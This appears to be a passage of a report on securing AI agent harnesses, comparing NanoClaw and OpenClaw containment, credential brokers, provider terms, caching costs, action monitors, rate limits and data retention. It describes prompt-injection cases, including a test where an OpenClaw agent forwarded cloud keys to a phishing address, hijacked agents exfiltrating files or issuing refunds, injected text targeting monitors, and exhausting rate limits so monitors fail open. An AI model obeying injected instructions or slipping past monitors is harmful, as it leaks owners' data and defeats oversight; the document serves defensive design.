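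### How NanoClaw confines an agent

Gavriel Cohen, a software engineer, released NanoClaw on 31 January 2026 after looking through OpenClaw's code. He found nearly 400,000 lines and hundreds of dependencies, and told VentureBeat (2026) that "nobody's reviewing" a codebase of that size. NanoClaw's core was about 500 lines.

When a message arrives, one program on the host checks which chat and sender it came from, puts it in a queue and starts a Docker container for that session. According to NanoClaw's *Security model*, the agent inside runs without administrator rights and can access only the folders that NanoClaw mounts (makes visible) in the container: the session's own folder, the workspace of its "agent group" and some shared code it cannot change. It can't access the owner's home directory or SSH keys. It can read its own configuration but not rewrite it to grant itself more access.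 When the session ends, Docker deletes the container.

An owner can mount additional folders only if they are on an allowlist stored where no container can reach it. If the list does not exist, NanoClaw mounts no additional folders. Certain names, such as `.ssh` and `.aws`, stay blocked even if the owner lists them.

Credentials stay outside the container too, in a broker called OneCLI Agent Vault. NanoClaw's credentials guide describes how a request gets its key:

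1. NanoClaw starts the container with a setting that directs web requests through the vault's gateway on the host.
2. The agent calls a service such as GitHub, without a valid key.
3. The gateway looks up the service's address among its stored secrets and checks whether that agent may use the matching one.
4. If the owner has asked to approve each use, the gateway holds the request open and NanoClaw sends an administrator a card with two buttons. If nobody answers, the gateway refuses.
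5. The gateway writes the real key into the request and sends it on.

Some tools won't start without a credential file, so NanoClaw gives them one that contains a placeholder, which the gateway replaces with the real credential in outgoing requests. NanoClaw no longer has an option to put raw keys in the container.

A hijacked agent can therefore use a credential but not copy it. If the email assistant may call the payment service to look up orders, an injected instruction could still make it issue a refund, unless the credential doesn't allow refunds or a person has to approve the call. OneCLI's *NanoClaw Now Uses Agent Vault as Its Default Credential Layer* claims only to limit the damage from bad decisions that involve outside services, and says this is a narrower claim than most security tools make.

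The design has gaps, most of which NanoClaw's documentation describes. The gateway handles only traffic from programs that use the proxy setting, so a hijacked agent can open a direct connection and send any file it can read to any address on the internet. An option called egress lockdown blocks direct connections, but it is off by default because it breaks tools that need them. OpenClaw's sandbox, when enabled, is stricter on this point than NanoClaw's standard container.

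NanoClaw keeps state between sessions. The container disappears, but every session in an agent group shares a workspace with a memory folder that the agent can write to, so the delayed invoice fraud would work here.

An ordinary Docker container is a weaker barrier than a virtual machine because it shares the host's kernel, the core of the host's operating system. *ClawLess* (2026) counts 37 published Docker vulnerabilities in ten years, five of them rated above 9 out of 10 for severity, and one for containers that put a second kernel between the program and the host. Docker and the makers of NanoClaw now let users run NanoClaw inside Docker Sandboxes, which adds another disposable boundary.

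The NanoClaw project, much like OpenClaw, decides for itself what counts as a flaw. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) reported an attack that opened a remote shell in NanoClaw's container and took data out of it. The project answered on 23 May that this was not a vulnerability, because its threat model already assumes that anyone who controls an agent can take everything in that agent's environment. The answer is consistent, and the container does protect the rest of the owner's machine, which OpenClaw's default settings do not. But it does not protect files the owner has mounted in it, such as a folder of client contracts.

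| | OpenClaw | NanoClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Where commands run by default | On the Gateway's machine, without prompts | In a separate container for each session |
| Files within reach by default | Whatever the account running it can open | Folders that NanoClaw mounts |
| Network access from the sandbox | None, once the owner turns the sandbox on | Open, until the owner turns on egress lockdown |
| Memory between sessions | Kept | Kept, and shared within an agent group |
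| Runtime code | 434,453 lines, 70 direct dependencies | About 29,300 lines, 12 direct dependencies |

The code counts come from the website of NanoClaw, a rival of OpenClaw, but a gap of nearly fifteen to one is too large to depend much on the counting method. NanoClaw has grown a great deal since Cohen's 500 lines, and each channel or provider a user installs adds more. According to the website, a developer can understand it in an afternoon. Reading 29,300 lines in four hours means about 120 lines a minute, which is enough to learn how the parts fit together but far too fast for a security review. A small firm could still pay someone to read the code properly over a week or two, but few independent developers could afford the same for OpenClaw.

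The advisory counts are weaker evidence about the two designs than they seem. OpenClaw had passed 200,000 stars on GitHub, the code-hosting site, within weeks of its relaunch, and NanoClaw has about 31,000, so many more people have been looking for vulnerabilities in OpenClaw. OpenClaw's defaults are better evidence, because anyone can check them and they don't depend on how many researchers examined it.

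Some attacks would succeed against either kind of harness. The newsletter tl;dr sec reports a test by Itay Yashar of the security firm Varonis, who gave an OpenClaw agent a Gmail inbox full of invented credentials and customer records and sent it phishing emails. The agent failed both social-engineering tests when running on models from Google and OpenAI. In one, a message asked for access to a test system, and the agent forwarded cloud keys and database passwords to an outside address. Putting the agent in a container would not have prevented the leak, because it found the secrets in a mailbox it was allowed to read and sent them with a tool it was allowed to use.

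### Does isolation earn any allowance?

NanoClaw was built on the Agent SDK, so people who run it for themselves can expect their Claude plan to cover the usage. OpenClaw users who sign in with the same plan have had to pay extra since April.

For subscribers, the plan allowance depends on whether the harness uses the SDK, not on how isolated or easy to inspect it is. If Cohen removed NanoClaw's containers and vault but kept the SDK, subscribers' usage would still count against their plans. An OpenClaw user who locked his agent in a virtual machine with no secrets and a single permitted website would still pay for extra usage. If someone replaced NanoClaw's SDK with a short, readable loop that sent the same login token, the harness would be easier to inspect but would lose the plan allowance. With an API key, Anthropic permits all of these setups, as well as OpenClaw with its sandbox off.

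In each case the result depends on whose loop sends the request and how the user signed in. Anthropic's legal page for Claude Code mentions sandboxes once, as an example of where a business might install the program.

The other providers' rules don't favour isolated, inspectable harnesses either. OpenAI's published conditions for using a ChatGPT plan in other tools cover consent, shared credentials and resale. OpenAI tolerates OpenClaw, but that is poor evidence that it judged the design safe, because Steinberger works there and SecurityWeek (2026) reports that the company gives the OpenClaw Foundation money and technical support. Users of both OpenClaw and OpenCode, two quite different programs, complained about Google's suspensions.

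Providers cannot easily check whether a harness is isolated, because they receive its requests but cannot see the machine that sent them. A harness could send a statement that it runs in a locked container, but OpenCode's imitation of Claude Code has already shown that such statements are weak evidence. A provider could instead approve particular releases after an outside audit and require that isolation be on by default. OpenAI already requires developers to apply to its partner scheme, and could ask about sandboxing in the application. An owner could still switch the protection off, but most people leave defaults alone, so the requirement would still affect most users.

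### Restricting OpenClaw as a safety measure

Anthropic gave capacity as its reason for the April cut-off, but the rule might have made people safer anyway. OpenClaw was by far the most popular of these agents, and it ran commands on the owner's machine without asking for approval. Weak defaults do the most harm in an agent that works around the clock and reads messages from strangers, and per-token billing also makes that kind of use the most expensive. Each casual user who then gave up OpenClaw left one fewer machine exposed. On this view, it doesn't matter that the rule didn't take security into account, because it affected the risky program most.

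The exposure counts don't support this. longform.social, citing a Censys scan, puts the number of exposed copies at 63,070 on 31 March, less than half the February peak. That fall came before the cut-off on 4 April. In August, *ASTELD* (2026) cited reports of more than 500,000 copies facing the internet, over 15,000 of them open to takeover by known methods. Both figures are second-hand, and the scans behind them probably counted different things. They therefore can't show that exposure rose because of the rule or despite it, but they also show no lasting drop after it.

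A change in billing also doesn't alter the settings of the installations that remain. An OpenClaw user who objected to Anthropic's price could pay for extra usage, use an API key or switch to a ChatGPT plan, and his agent would still run commands without asking for approval. If he moved to a cheaper model that resists prompt injection less well, his agent would be less secure than before. Securing these installations takes more tedious work. A study of 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues, *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), collected 543 suggestions from OpenClaw users and found that a secure installation needs several layers of defence rather than a single fix.

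The April rule also applied to every outside harness that used a Claude login, whether or not it was safe. It probably deterred some people from running unsafe agents, but nobody has measured how many. Requiring harnesses to ship with the sandbox on would have addressed the danger directly without restricting the safe ones.

### What an auditor can read when Claude Code is inside

NanoClaw's claim to be readable holds only for its own code. The 29,300 lines cover the program that receives messages, starts containers and delivers replies, but not the agent loop, which comes from Anthropic with the Agent SDK. At the launch, a person or a second AI could audit the part Cohen had written in about eight minutes, though VentureBeat wrote that this was true of "the entire system".

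Anthropic's hosting conditions make this limit formal for businesses, which must run the Claude Code binary (the finished program) unmodified. Suppose the two-person team builds a hosted coding service this way, and a customer hires an auditor before trusting the service with her repository. The auditor can read all of the team's outer code and check which folders the container can access, which instructions the team passes to Claude Code and which network addresses are open. The auditor can also test the container from the inside by trying to read a forbidden file or connect to a forbidden site.

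She can observe a good deal of Claude Code's behaviour as well. The program has to send its requests to Anthropic through the network, and if they pass through a broker like NanoClaw's, the broker can see them. NanoClaw's approval cards can show a preview of a request's body, so the contents are visible at that point. The files Claude Code changes and the commands it starts leave traces in the container. (How far such traces amount to a proper record is a separate matter, which depends on what the provider returns.)

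However, she cannot read the logic that connects these events. If Claude Code approves one command without asking and stops at another, she can repeat the test many times and still not know which rule it applied, or what it would do in a case she didn't think of. If she finds a fault, the team can't patch its own copy. It can report the problem through Anthropic's vulnerability programme, tighten the container around the program and wait for a new version, which may differ from the one she tested. A commenter on Hacker News advised treating the big companies' harnesses like any other unknown binary from the internet.

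This affects where a careful developer should put the harness. Another participant in the same discussion, who had built his own agent, argued that a harness needs no sandbox if it only forwards commands to one. His loop had no code for running commands locally, so it could not do so. That argument is sound when an auditor can read the loop's source. With Claude Code, she would have to trust that no such code exists, and in fact the program is designed to run commands where it is installed. The prudent choice is NanoClaw's arrangement, which runs the loop and everything it starts inside the container.

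The condition has some security value too. If every host runs the same published program, Anthropic can fix a flaw for all of them once a researcher finds it. Customers also sign in through this program, so a host able to alter it could make it copy their login tokens.

The rule that a host must keep every built-in sign-in method works against isolation. A cautious host might want to permit only keys held in a broker, so that customers never paste secrets into the sandbox. Under the rule's plain wording, the host may offer and recommend the broker but may not switch off the riskier methods.

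None of this applies to a developer who writes the whole agent loop and calls the model with an API key. All of that harness's code can be open to inspection, though the model remains closed and the developer pays by the token.

### Credential brokers and the ban on storing login tokens

Anthropic's rules allow the broker pattern with an API key. They expressly let customers keep their own keys in a secrets manager, and a broker is a secrets manager with a proxy attached. The team behind the email assistant can therefore use one without any doubt about the terms.

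NanoClaw's setup program lets users connect either a Claude subscription or an API key. If the user chooses the subscription, the program runs Anthropic's own command, `claude setup-token`, which opens the normal sign-in page in a browser. The program then captures the resulting token and stores it in the vault, and the gateway adds it to the agent's requests. Under Anthropic's terms, developers may not "collect, store, or intermediate Claude.ai credentials or session tokens".

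The wording is clear enough for a hosted service. If the two-person team kept its customers' Claude tokens in a vault on its own server, it would be storing and relaying them, even if the tokens were well encrypted and the broker hid them from the agent.

It is less certain whether the rules allow a person to run NanoClaw on her own computer with her Claude subscription. She signs in on Anthropic's page, as the terms require. The token stays on her machine, in a vault she controls, and NanoClaw's developers never receive it. If the ban is about who has custody of the token, nobody has broken it. But NanoClaw's developers wrote the software that captures the token and passes it along, and Anthropic also forbids developers to offer Claude.ai login in their own applications. A setup screen that lists a Claude subscription as a choice looks a lot like such an offer. On that reading the developers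 would be in breach, but the account Anthropic could restrict is the user's, even though she only followed the instructions.

Several ordinary variations make it harder still:

- She may put the vault on a second machine, which NanoClaw supports. If she rents that machine from a friend's hosting company, someone else is now arguably storing her token.
- She may add the agent to a family or team chat, where other people's requests run on her plan. Anthropic's limits assume "ordinary, individual usage", and the terms don't say whether a message from her brother counts.
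- She may publish her modified copy, as NanoClaw's maintainers encourage. At that point she is a developer herself, and the login screen in her copy is hers to answer for.

The `claude setup-token` command somewhat supports her case, because giving the user a token implies that she may put it somewhere. It does not establish whether another developer's program may do this for her.

A strict reading of the ban would also push her toward the less secure arrangement. Anthropic clearly allows an end user to sign in to unmodified Claude Code with her own plan. If she does that inside a container, the program needs the token there, where a hijacked agent that can run commands may be able to read it. Anthropic's engineers moved credentials out to a broker in Managed Agents, but the ban's wording leaves it unclear whether she may do the same with her token. An exception for tokens that stay under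 the subscriber's control, on her own equipment, would remove the problem without letting any company collect other people's logins. Until Anthropic writes one, she can put an API key in the vault instead and, on a Max plan, pay for at least some of its use with the monthly credits.

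## What do prices and rate limits do to a more careful design?

Developers who pay by the token pay again for text the model has already read, because the harness resends it at each turn. Splitting a job into short sessions, checking each action with a second model and waiting for a person's approval all change the bill. The size of the change depends mainly on prompt caching, the discount providers give for repeated text.

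### What a forty-turn job costs

Suppose the email assistant needs 40 turns to fix the bug its user asked about. The team's instructions, the tool descriptions and the project guidance come to S = 10,000 tokens. Each turn adds k = 2,000 tokens of model output and tool results. The first request contains S tokens, the next S + k, and the fortieth S + 39k, or 88,000. Over n turns the total input is

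nS + k × n(n − 1)/2

For this job, the total is 400,000 + 1,560,000 = 1.96 million input tokens, of which only 88,000 are new. At Claude Opus 5.5's price of $4 per million input tokens, the input costs $7.84. The output costs much less, at 40 cents for the whole job if the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens in each turn.

The second term of the formula grows with the square of the number of turns. An 80-turn job sends 7.12 million tokens, 3.6 times as many as a 40-turn job.

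Prompt caching cuts the price of the repeated part of a request. The harness marks a point in its request, and the provider's servers keep the processed form of everything before that point. If a later request begins with exactly the same text, the servers reuse the stored form. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and storing it for an hour costs twice that price. Each reuse restarts the storage period. Reading stored text costs a tenth of the input price on most Claude models, a twentieth on Opus 5.5 and a fortieth on Fable 5.2.

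With caching, the team pays to store each token once and to read it on every later turn of the 40-turn job. On Opus 5.5, storing 88,000 tokens costs 44 cents and reading 1.872 million costs 37 cents, so the input bill falls from $7.84 to 81 cents. The team gives up no privacy, since Anthropic keeps the stored form only in memory and allows caching under zero data retention.

OpenAI's prices follow the same pattern, with longer cache lifetimes. *Flagship models* lists storage for 30 minutes at 1.25 times the input price and for 12 hours at 2.5 times. Reading cached text costs a tenth of the input price on GPT-6 Astra and a twentieth on GPT-6.1 Sol. Google charges a tenth of the input price for cached text on Gemini 3.8 Flash, plus a storage fee of $0.50 per million tokens per hour until the end of 2026 and $1.00 after that. At the 2026 rate, storing the assistant's 88,000 tokens would cost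 about four cents an hour.

### Does forgetting still save money?

A team that wants to limit how long an injected instruction survives can split the job into four fresh sessions of ten turns. Each session starts with the same 10,000-token prompt and a 3,000-token handover note describing the work so far. For the first session, the note is the user's brief. Each session sends 10 × 13,000 + 2,000 × 45 = 220,000 tokens, so all four send 880,000, less than half of what the single long session sends.

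That saves a lot of money without caching but very little with it, because the discarded history was already cheap to read. The model also has to write three of the notes, and output tokens cost the most. The table shows the input cost of both designs, and its four-session columns also include the cost of writing the notes.

| Model | One session, no caching | Four sessions, no caching | One session, cached | Four sessions, cached |
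|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $9.80 | $4.63 | $1.49 | $1.21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $7.84 | $3.70 | $0.81 | $0.81 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $15.68 | $7.40 | $1.25 | $1.46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $19.60 | $9.25 | $2.97 | $2.41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $3.92 | $1.85 | $0.41 | $0.40 |

On Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, where cached text costs a tenth of the input price, splitting the job still saves 19%. On Opus 5.5, cached text costs a twentieth of the input price, and splitting the job saves nothing. On Fable 5.2, the split design costs 16% more than the long session. Anthropic estimates that Opus 5.5 costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical workloads, although its listed token prices are only 20% lower. Most of the difference comes from cheaper cache reads, which save the most money for agents that carry a long history.

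Recent price cuts have removed a financial reason to keep sessions short and let the agent forget, but on Opus 5.5 shorter sessions still cost about the same as longer ones. The team should choose them for security and treat the handover notes with suspicion. If the harness fills in a fixed form instead of notes (files changed, tests passed, steps remaining), it saves most of the 18 cents they cost and leaves less room for an attacker to plant a sentence.

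Splitting longer jobs into short sessions still saves money, because caching makes the squared term smaller without removing it. On Opus 5.5, an 80-turn job costs $2.23 in one cached session and $1.63 in eight short ones, including the notes. Some models also cost more per token for long prompts. Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model, costs five times as much per token once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens, which this job would reach on its 47th turn in one session. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the threshold is 272,000 tokens, above which the whole request is charged at twice the usual input price and 1.5 times the usual output price.

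The cached figures for four sessions assume that the sessions share one stored copy of the fixed prompt, which the developer has to arrange on Anthropic's platform. Automatic caching, the simplest setting, places its mark at the end of the latest message, so a new session with a different message can't reuse the stored copy. The harness has to mark the end of the fixed prompt itself, and each session has to begin before the copy expires. Otherwise the four sessions cost 95 cents on Opus 5.5 instead of 81.

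Anthropic also never shares caches between workspaces, which are divisions of a single account. If the team gives each of its customers a separate workspace, each customer's first session has to store the fixed prompt again. That costs five cents per customer on Opus 5.5, a small price for keeping customers apart.

### Precautions that spoil the cache

Some precautions cost more than they seem to because they interrupt the match between one request and the next.

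Human approval can raise costs because the stored copy may expire while the assistant waits. Suppose the assistant wants to send an email at turn 20, and the user takes ten minutes to approve it. Anthropic's five-minute copy has expired by then, so the next request has to store 48,000 tokens again. This costs 24 cents, whereas reading them from the copy would have cost one cent. The team could buy one-hour storage for the whole job, but that adds 26 cents, so it saves money only if users are often slow. The team could keep the copy alive more cheaply by sending a request with an output limit of zero every four minutes or so. Each request costs about a cent, although Anthropic rejects such requests if they use certain options, such as streaming. OpenAI's 30-minute storage suits human approval better because a user has time to finish a phone call before answering.

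Changing the agent's tools partway through a job has a similar effect. A cautious team might want to withdraw the send-mail tool as soon as the agent has read a stranger's message. But Anthropic places tool descriptions at the start of the prompt, so editing them invalidates everything cached after them. The team can get the same protection at no extra cost by leaving the description in place and programming the harness to refuse calls to the tool.

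Adding a tool during a conversation is now cheap too. A beta feature from September 2026 lets a harness do this without disturbing the stored text, on models that support it. The agent can therefore start with a narrow set of tools and receive more after someone approves them.

Record-keeping can cause the most expensive mistake. If a developer puts the time or a request number at the top of each prompt to make the logs easier to follow, no two requests begin alike. With caching on, the developer then pays the storage price for all 1.96 million tokens. The job costs $9.80 on Opus 5.5, more than it would without caching. The developer can avoid this by recording the time or number in the harness's own log, or by putting it at the end of the prompt, after the part that repeats.

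### The price of a second pair of eyes

Suppose the team adds a monitor that checks each action before the harness carries it out. For each check, the monitor reads 6,000 tokens containing the team's safety policy, the user's request, the proposed call and the few steps that led to it. Over 40 actions, it reads 240,000 tokens.

The monitor's cost depends almost entirely on which model it uses. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists a price of $0.10 per million input tokens for prompts of this size, so the monitor costs 2.4 cents and adds 3% to the agent's cached input bill. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8, so the same monitor costs $1.92 and more than triples that bill.

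Without caching, the agent cost $7.84, and a Fable monitor would have added only a quarter of that. Caching lowers the price of the agent's repeated history, but a monitor that receives a newly assembled excerpt each time gets no discount. The monitor has therefore become the expensive part of the design, at least for developers who want a strong model in that role.

The team can recover much of this by arranging the monitor's prompt well. The table below compares three layouts, counting only input tokens. In the middle column, 4,000 of the 6,000 tokens are a policy and a user request that stay the same throughout the job. In the last column, the monitor follows the whole conversation from the start, as the agent does.

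| Monitor | Excerpts at full price | Excerpts with the fixed part cached | Whole conversation, cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.02 | $0.01 | $0.03 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.96 | $0.37 | $0.81 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $1.92 | $0.71 | $1.25 |

On Fable 5.2, a monitor that follows the whole conversation costs less than one that reads short excerpts at full price. It can also detect that the address in a proposed email first appeared in a stranger's bug report 15 turns earlier. An excerpt would probably omit that report. But a monitor that reads the whole conversation also reads the injected instruction, which the attacker may have written with the monitor in mind.

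A team might also have Haiku check every action and send only the doubtful ones to Fable. If Haiku sends four of the 40, the two models together cost about 22 cents. But Fable won't check an attack that Haiku mistakenly approves, so the team would need to test Haiku on realistic injections before relying on it.

Anthropic's *Pricing* offers a 50% discount on batches of requests that can wait, which halves the cost of checks that don't need to happen immediately. A Fable review of the previous day's actions would cost 96 cents per job, even without caching, but it could only find leaks that had already happened.

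### Keeping untrusted text away from the main model

A different approach is to keep the model that chooses actions from reading any untrusted text. The best-known published design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov, Fan and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to fulfil it. Another model, which has no tools, extracts values from emails and web pages. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks every tool call against a set of rules.

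On a benchmark of agent tasks, CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as ordinary tool calling in the median task. Without caching, those ratios would raise the cost of the assistant's 40-turn job from about $8.24 to $23. The ratios date from early 2025, and they can't be applied directly to a bill that includes caching discounts. On some models, text that repeats from call to call, such as a description of the permitted programming language, now costs a twentieth or less of its full price, while the extra output still costs the full amount.

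A simpler form of separation can save money. If the eleven emails contain 1,000 tokens each and enter the main conversation, they stay in it for 39 requests and add 14 cents to the cached Opus bill, or $1.72 without caching. The team could instead have Haiku read each email separately, with 1,000 tokens of instructions, and return only a category, a sender and a one-line description. That takes 22,000 input tokens and costs about a fifth of a cent. This protects less well than CaMeL because the description can still carry an injected phrase, but it limits an attacker to one line instead of a whole message.

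### How far a plan or a monthly credit goes

The 40-turn job costs about $1.21 on Opus 5.5 with caching, including output. A Haiku monitor that returns a 100-token verdict on each action raises this to $1.24, and a Fable monitor that reads uncached excerpts raises it to $3.29.

The $100 monthly API credit that comes with a Max plan would therefore pay for about 80 jobs with the cheap monitor or 30 with the strong one. If the harness didn't use caching, the credit would run out after 12 jobs. Eighty jobs a month, or nearly four per working day, is useful for a person running a well-isolated agent at home.

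The plan's own allowance probably covers many more jobs than the credit does. Anthropic doesn't state the allowance in tokens, but the Hacker News estimate from January was more than $1,000 of usage on a $200 plan. That much usage would cover over 800 of these jobs, five times as many as the $200 credit on today's Ultra plan. Token prices and plan limits have both changed since January, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

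When a subscriber's agent runs on the Agent SDK, a flat plan also hides the price of a monitor, because checking each action with a second model uses up her allowance sooner instead of adding to her bill. According to Anthropic's *Plans & pricing*, Max gives five times as much usage as Pro in each five-hour and weekly period, while Ultra gives ten times Pro's weekly usage and has no five-hour limit for verified accounts. Max subscribers can use at most half of their weekly limit on Fable. Pro subscribers have to buy separate usage credits for it, so the flat fee on the cheapest paid plan doesn't cover a strong monitor.

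For the two-person team, a monthly credit would cover only a trial period, and its API account is also subject to rate limits.

### Rate limits for a small account

Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a monthly spending cap and, for each model, limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute. Anthropic automatically places customers in a tier based on their history, and customers can ask to move up.

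| Tier | Monthly spending cap | Opus 5.5 input tokens per minute | Fable 5.2 input tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $500 | 2 million | 500,000 |
| Build | $1,000 | 5 million | 1.5 million |
| Scale | $200,000 | 10 million | 4 million |

New customers may begin below Start, in an Evaluation tier whose lower limits Anthropic raises as they use the service.

Text that a harness reads from the cache doesn't count toward the per-minute limits, while new text and text being stored do. If the 40-turn job takes ten minutes, it sends an average of 196,000 tokens a minute. Without caching, all of them count, and an account in the Start tier could run about ten such jobs at once on Opus 5.5. With caching, only 8,800 tokens a minute count, so the same account could run more than 200.

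These limits have risen sharply. In September 2025, Anthropic's highest standard tier allowed 2 million input and 400,000 output tokens per minute (Willison, 2025). The lowest regular tier now has the same limits for Opus 5.5.

The spending cap is more likely to limit a small product. At $1.24 a job, the $500 Start cap allows about 400 jobs a month, or 13 a day. With the uncached Fable monitor, it allows about 150 a month. A team with 20 customers who each need one job a day would exceed the Start cap with either monitor. With the Fable monitor, it would also exceed the Build cap, and would have to persuade Anthropic to move it to Scale before it could use that monitor for all its customers.

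A spending cap also protects the developer. At the full Start limits for Opus 5.5, a runaway or hijacked agent could spend about $16 a minute on new input and output and reach the $500 monthly cap in half an hour. Anthropic lets customers set lower caps for the whole account and for each workspace, and a team with a small budget has good reason to do so.

OpenAI limits requests and tokens per minute and per day, and a developer has to stop at whichever limit comes first, according to its *Rate limits*. These limits apply to organisations and projects, and each organisation also has a monthly usage limit. Future AGI, a vendor, lists five paid OpenAI tiers. The lowest requires $5 in total payments and allows $100 of usage a month, while the highest requires $1,000 and allows $200,000 a month. A middle tier requires only $100 and allows $1,000 a month, so a small team that pays its bills can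 move up fairly quickly.

A team that moves its assistant to OpenAI should find out how cached text counts toward the limits on its chosen model. If all of it counts, the 40-turn job uses 22 times as much of the per-minute allowance as it would under Anthropic's method.

Google's limits were the loosest in Willison's comparison. Customers who had spent $1,000 could send 8 million tokens a minute to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google has since replaced that model, so the figure reflects only its 2025 limits.

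### When the provider refuses the monitor

Suppose the assistant has read the fake bug report and proposes to email the settings file to the attacker. The harness holds the call and sends the monitor its 6,000 tokens. It gets back error 429, the standard code for too many requests, so without a verdict from the monitor, it has to determine whether to send the email.

This case is plausible because a monitor often reaches a limit before the agent it watches. When an agent takes four actions a minute, a monitor reading fresh excerpts uses 24,000 tokens a minute that count toward the limit, while the agent, with its history cached, uses 8,800. If both run on Fable 5.2 in the Start tier, they exhaust the shared limit at about 15 simultaneous jobs, and monitoring accounts for nearly three quarters of the usage. Caching the fixed part of the monitor's prompt roughly doubles the number of jobs that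 fit within the limit.

Few small teams run 15 jobs at once, but a small team can hit other limits sooner. Anthropic restricts how fast an account's usage of a model may grow. After a quiet night, a burst of customers at nine in the morning can cause requests to be rejected even though the account is well below its normal limit. Again, only new and newly stored text counts, so the monitor's counted usage climbs faster than the agent's. An attacker could also use up the allowance on purpose by filling the mailbox with long messages just before the one that matters.

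A harness that lets an action proceed when the monitor returns no verdict can lose most of the monitor's value, because an attack needs only one unchecked action. If Anthropic refused 2% of monitor calls at random, a 40-action job would have a 55% chance of at least one unchecked action. Real refusals come in clusters, so many jobs would have no unchecked actions and a few would have many in a row.

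Stopping every time is safer, but a job that halts over a label on a newsletter looks broken to users, and a developer who gets enough complaints may switch the monitor off. The wait can also outlast the five-minute cache, and the developer then pays to store the history again.

A better rule depends on what the action can do. If the monitor is unavailable, the assistant can keep labelling mail and reading files inside a sandbox with no open network connection, while the harness saves a record of those actions for a later check. The harness should hold any action that sends data out, spends money, deletes something or changes the live website. In the example, the assistant could open the settings file, but the harness would hold its email to the attacker.

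The harness should also respond differently to different refusals. Anthropic's ordinary rate-limit errors use code 429 and include the number of seconds to wait. An account that reaches its monthly cap gets the same code without a waiting time, and every retry fails until the next month or until Anthropic raises the cap. A spending limit set by the developer produces a different code, 400. A program that retries on every 429 and ignores other errors would keep retrying uselessly after reaching the monthly cap and would fail to notice that it had reached the developer's limit.

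Because the monthly cap covers the whole account, the agent stops at about the same time as its monitor, and the danger is limited to actions the model has already proposed. The risk lasts longer if the agent and monitor are paid for separately. Suppose a subscriber runs the agent on her Max plan and pays for the monitor with her monthly API credit. If the credit runs out and she doesn't buy more, the monitor stops until the next billing cycle, but the agent keeps running.

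Developers can prevent many of these failures by reserving capacity for the monitor. Anthropic sets separate per-minute limits for Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5, so an agent on Opus can't use up the allowance of a monitor on Haiku. If both must use the same model, the team can put them in different workspaces and restrict only the agent's. With a Fable limit of 500,000 tokens a minute, holding the agent to 130,000 leaves enough for the monitor. The team can cap the agent's monthly spending in the same way, for example at $450 of the $500, so that money remains to check the agent's last proposed action.

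## Can a small developer use the strongest models without the provider keeping the data?

Claude Fable 5.2 would make the strongest monitor for the team's email assistant, but Anthropic normally keeps everything developers send it for 30 days. That would include the user's mail if the monitor follows the whole conversation. To avoid this, the team would need zero data retention (ZDR) and Anthropic's express permission to use it with Fable.

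### What zero data retention promises

Anthropic agrees to keep no copy of a developer's data after answering only if the developer requests this from its sales team, and it turns the arrangement on separately for each organisation. The arrangement covers the Messages API, and Claude Code when it runs on a commercial organisation's API key. It doesn't cover Free, Pro, Max or Ultra plans, so someone who runs NanoClaw on her Max plan can't get it, however well she isolates the agent.

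Even under ZDR, Anthropic may keep data when the law requires it, and it may keep the inputs and outputs of a session flagged by its safety systems for up to two years. This could affect a user who has done nothing wrong. In the email example, the request containing the fake bug report also contains ten genuine emails, so if the attacker's text triggered a flag, Anthropic could keep the user's emails too.

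Anthropic is less clear about developers who have no ZDR agreement. Its API documentation says that it does not retain conversation content by default, except for "Covered Models", which require retention. But Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* calls 30-day retention "standard" and refers to organisations that already have it. Whichever Claude model the team uses, it should assume that Anthropic keeps the prompts for 30 days.

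Even if a developer turns off stored responses, OpenAI keeps an abuse-monitoring log, normally for up to 30 days. The log may contain prompts and responses.

A developer needs OpenAI's approval to keep content out of its abuse monitoring log, through either Zero Data Retention (ZDR) or Modified Abuse Monitoring. Modified Abuse Monitoring still lets the developer use features that store data. Under either control, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material because US law requires it to report them. Developers also need approval for one of these controls before OpenAI will store their data outside the United States. This matters to a small European company whose customers want their mail to stay in Europe.

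### Building the assistant from eligible features

A ZDR agreement does not cover every feature of the API. Anthropic lists which ones are eligible, and the two-person team could build most of its assistant in either an eligible or an ineligible way:

| Part of the assistant | Eligible for ZDR | Not eligible, and what Anthropic keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Running commands on the repository | Bash tool, run in the team's own sandbox | Hosted code execution: container data for up to 30 days |
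| Editing files | Text editor tool, run in the same sandbox | Hosted Managed Agents: session transcripts until the team deletes them |
| Reading attachments | PDFs sent inside the request | Files API: files until deletion or a set expiry date |
| Remembering preferences | Memory tool, with notes on the team's machines | Message threads: the conversation, in memory, for up to an hour after last use |
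| Reaching the mail server | The team's own mail tool | MCP connector, through which Anthropic's servers call outside tools: data under its standard policy |
| Reviewing yesterday's actions | Ordinary requests | Batch processing: 29 days |

Tools that run on the developer's machine are generally eligible, because Anthropic sees their results only as text in the next request. Hosted tools usually need to store something, such as a file, a job queue or a container. Web search and web fetching are exceptions, because they run on Anthropic's servers but store nothing after the response. They are eligible unless the developer uses dynamic filtering, though the websites they visit may still record the request.

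An assistant built from the middle column also fits the secure design well. Its commands run in a sandbox the team controls, and its notes stay where the team can lock or delete them. However, the team has to build and maintain that sandbox. A developer can avoid this work by using Anthropic's container, but zero retention then doesn't cover whatever goes into it.

Anthropic lets customers with zero data retention (ZDR) use features that ZDR doesn't cover. If one of the developers sends large attachments through the Files API, the call succeeds and the files remain on Anthropic's servers until someone deletes them or they expire. Organisations that use Anthropic's separate arrangement for health data under HIPAA, the US medical privacy law, get an error message instead.

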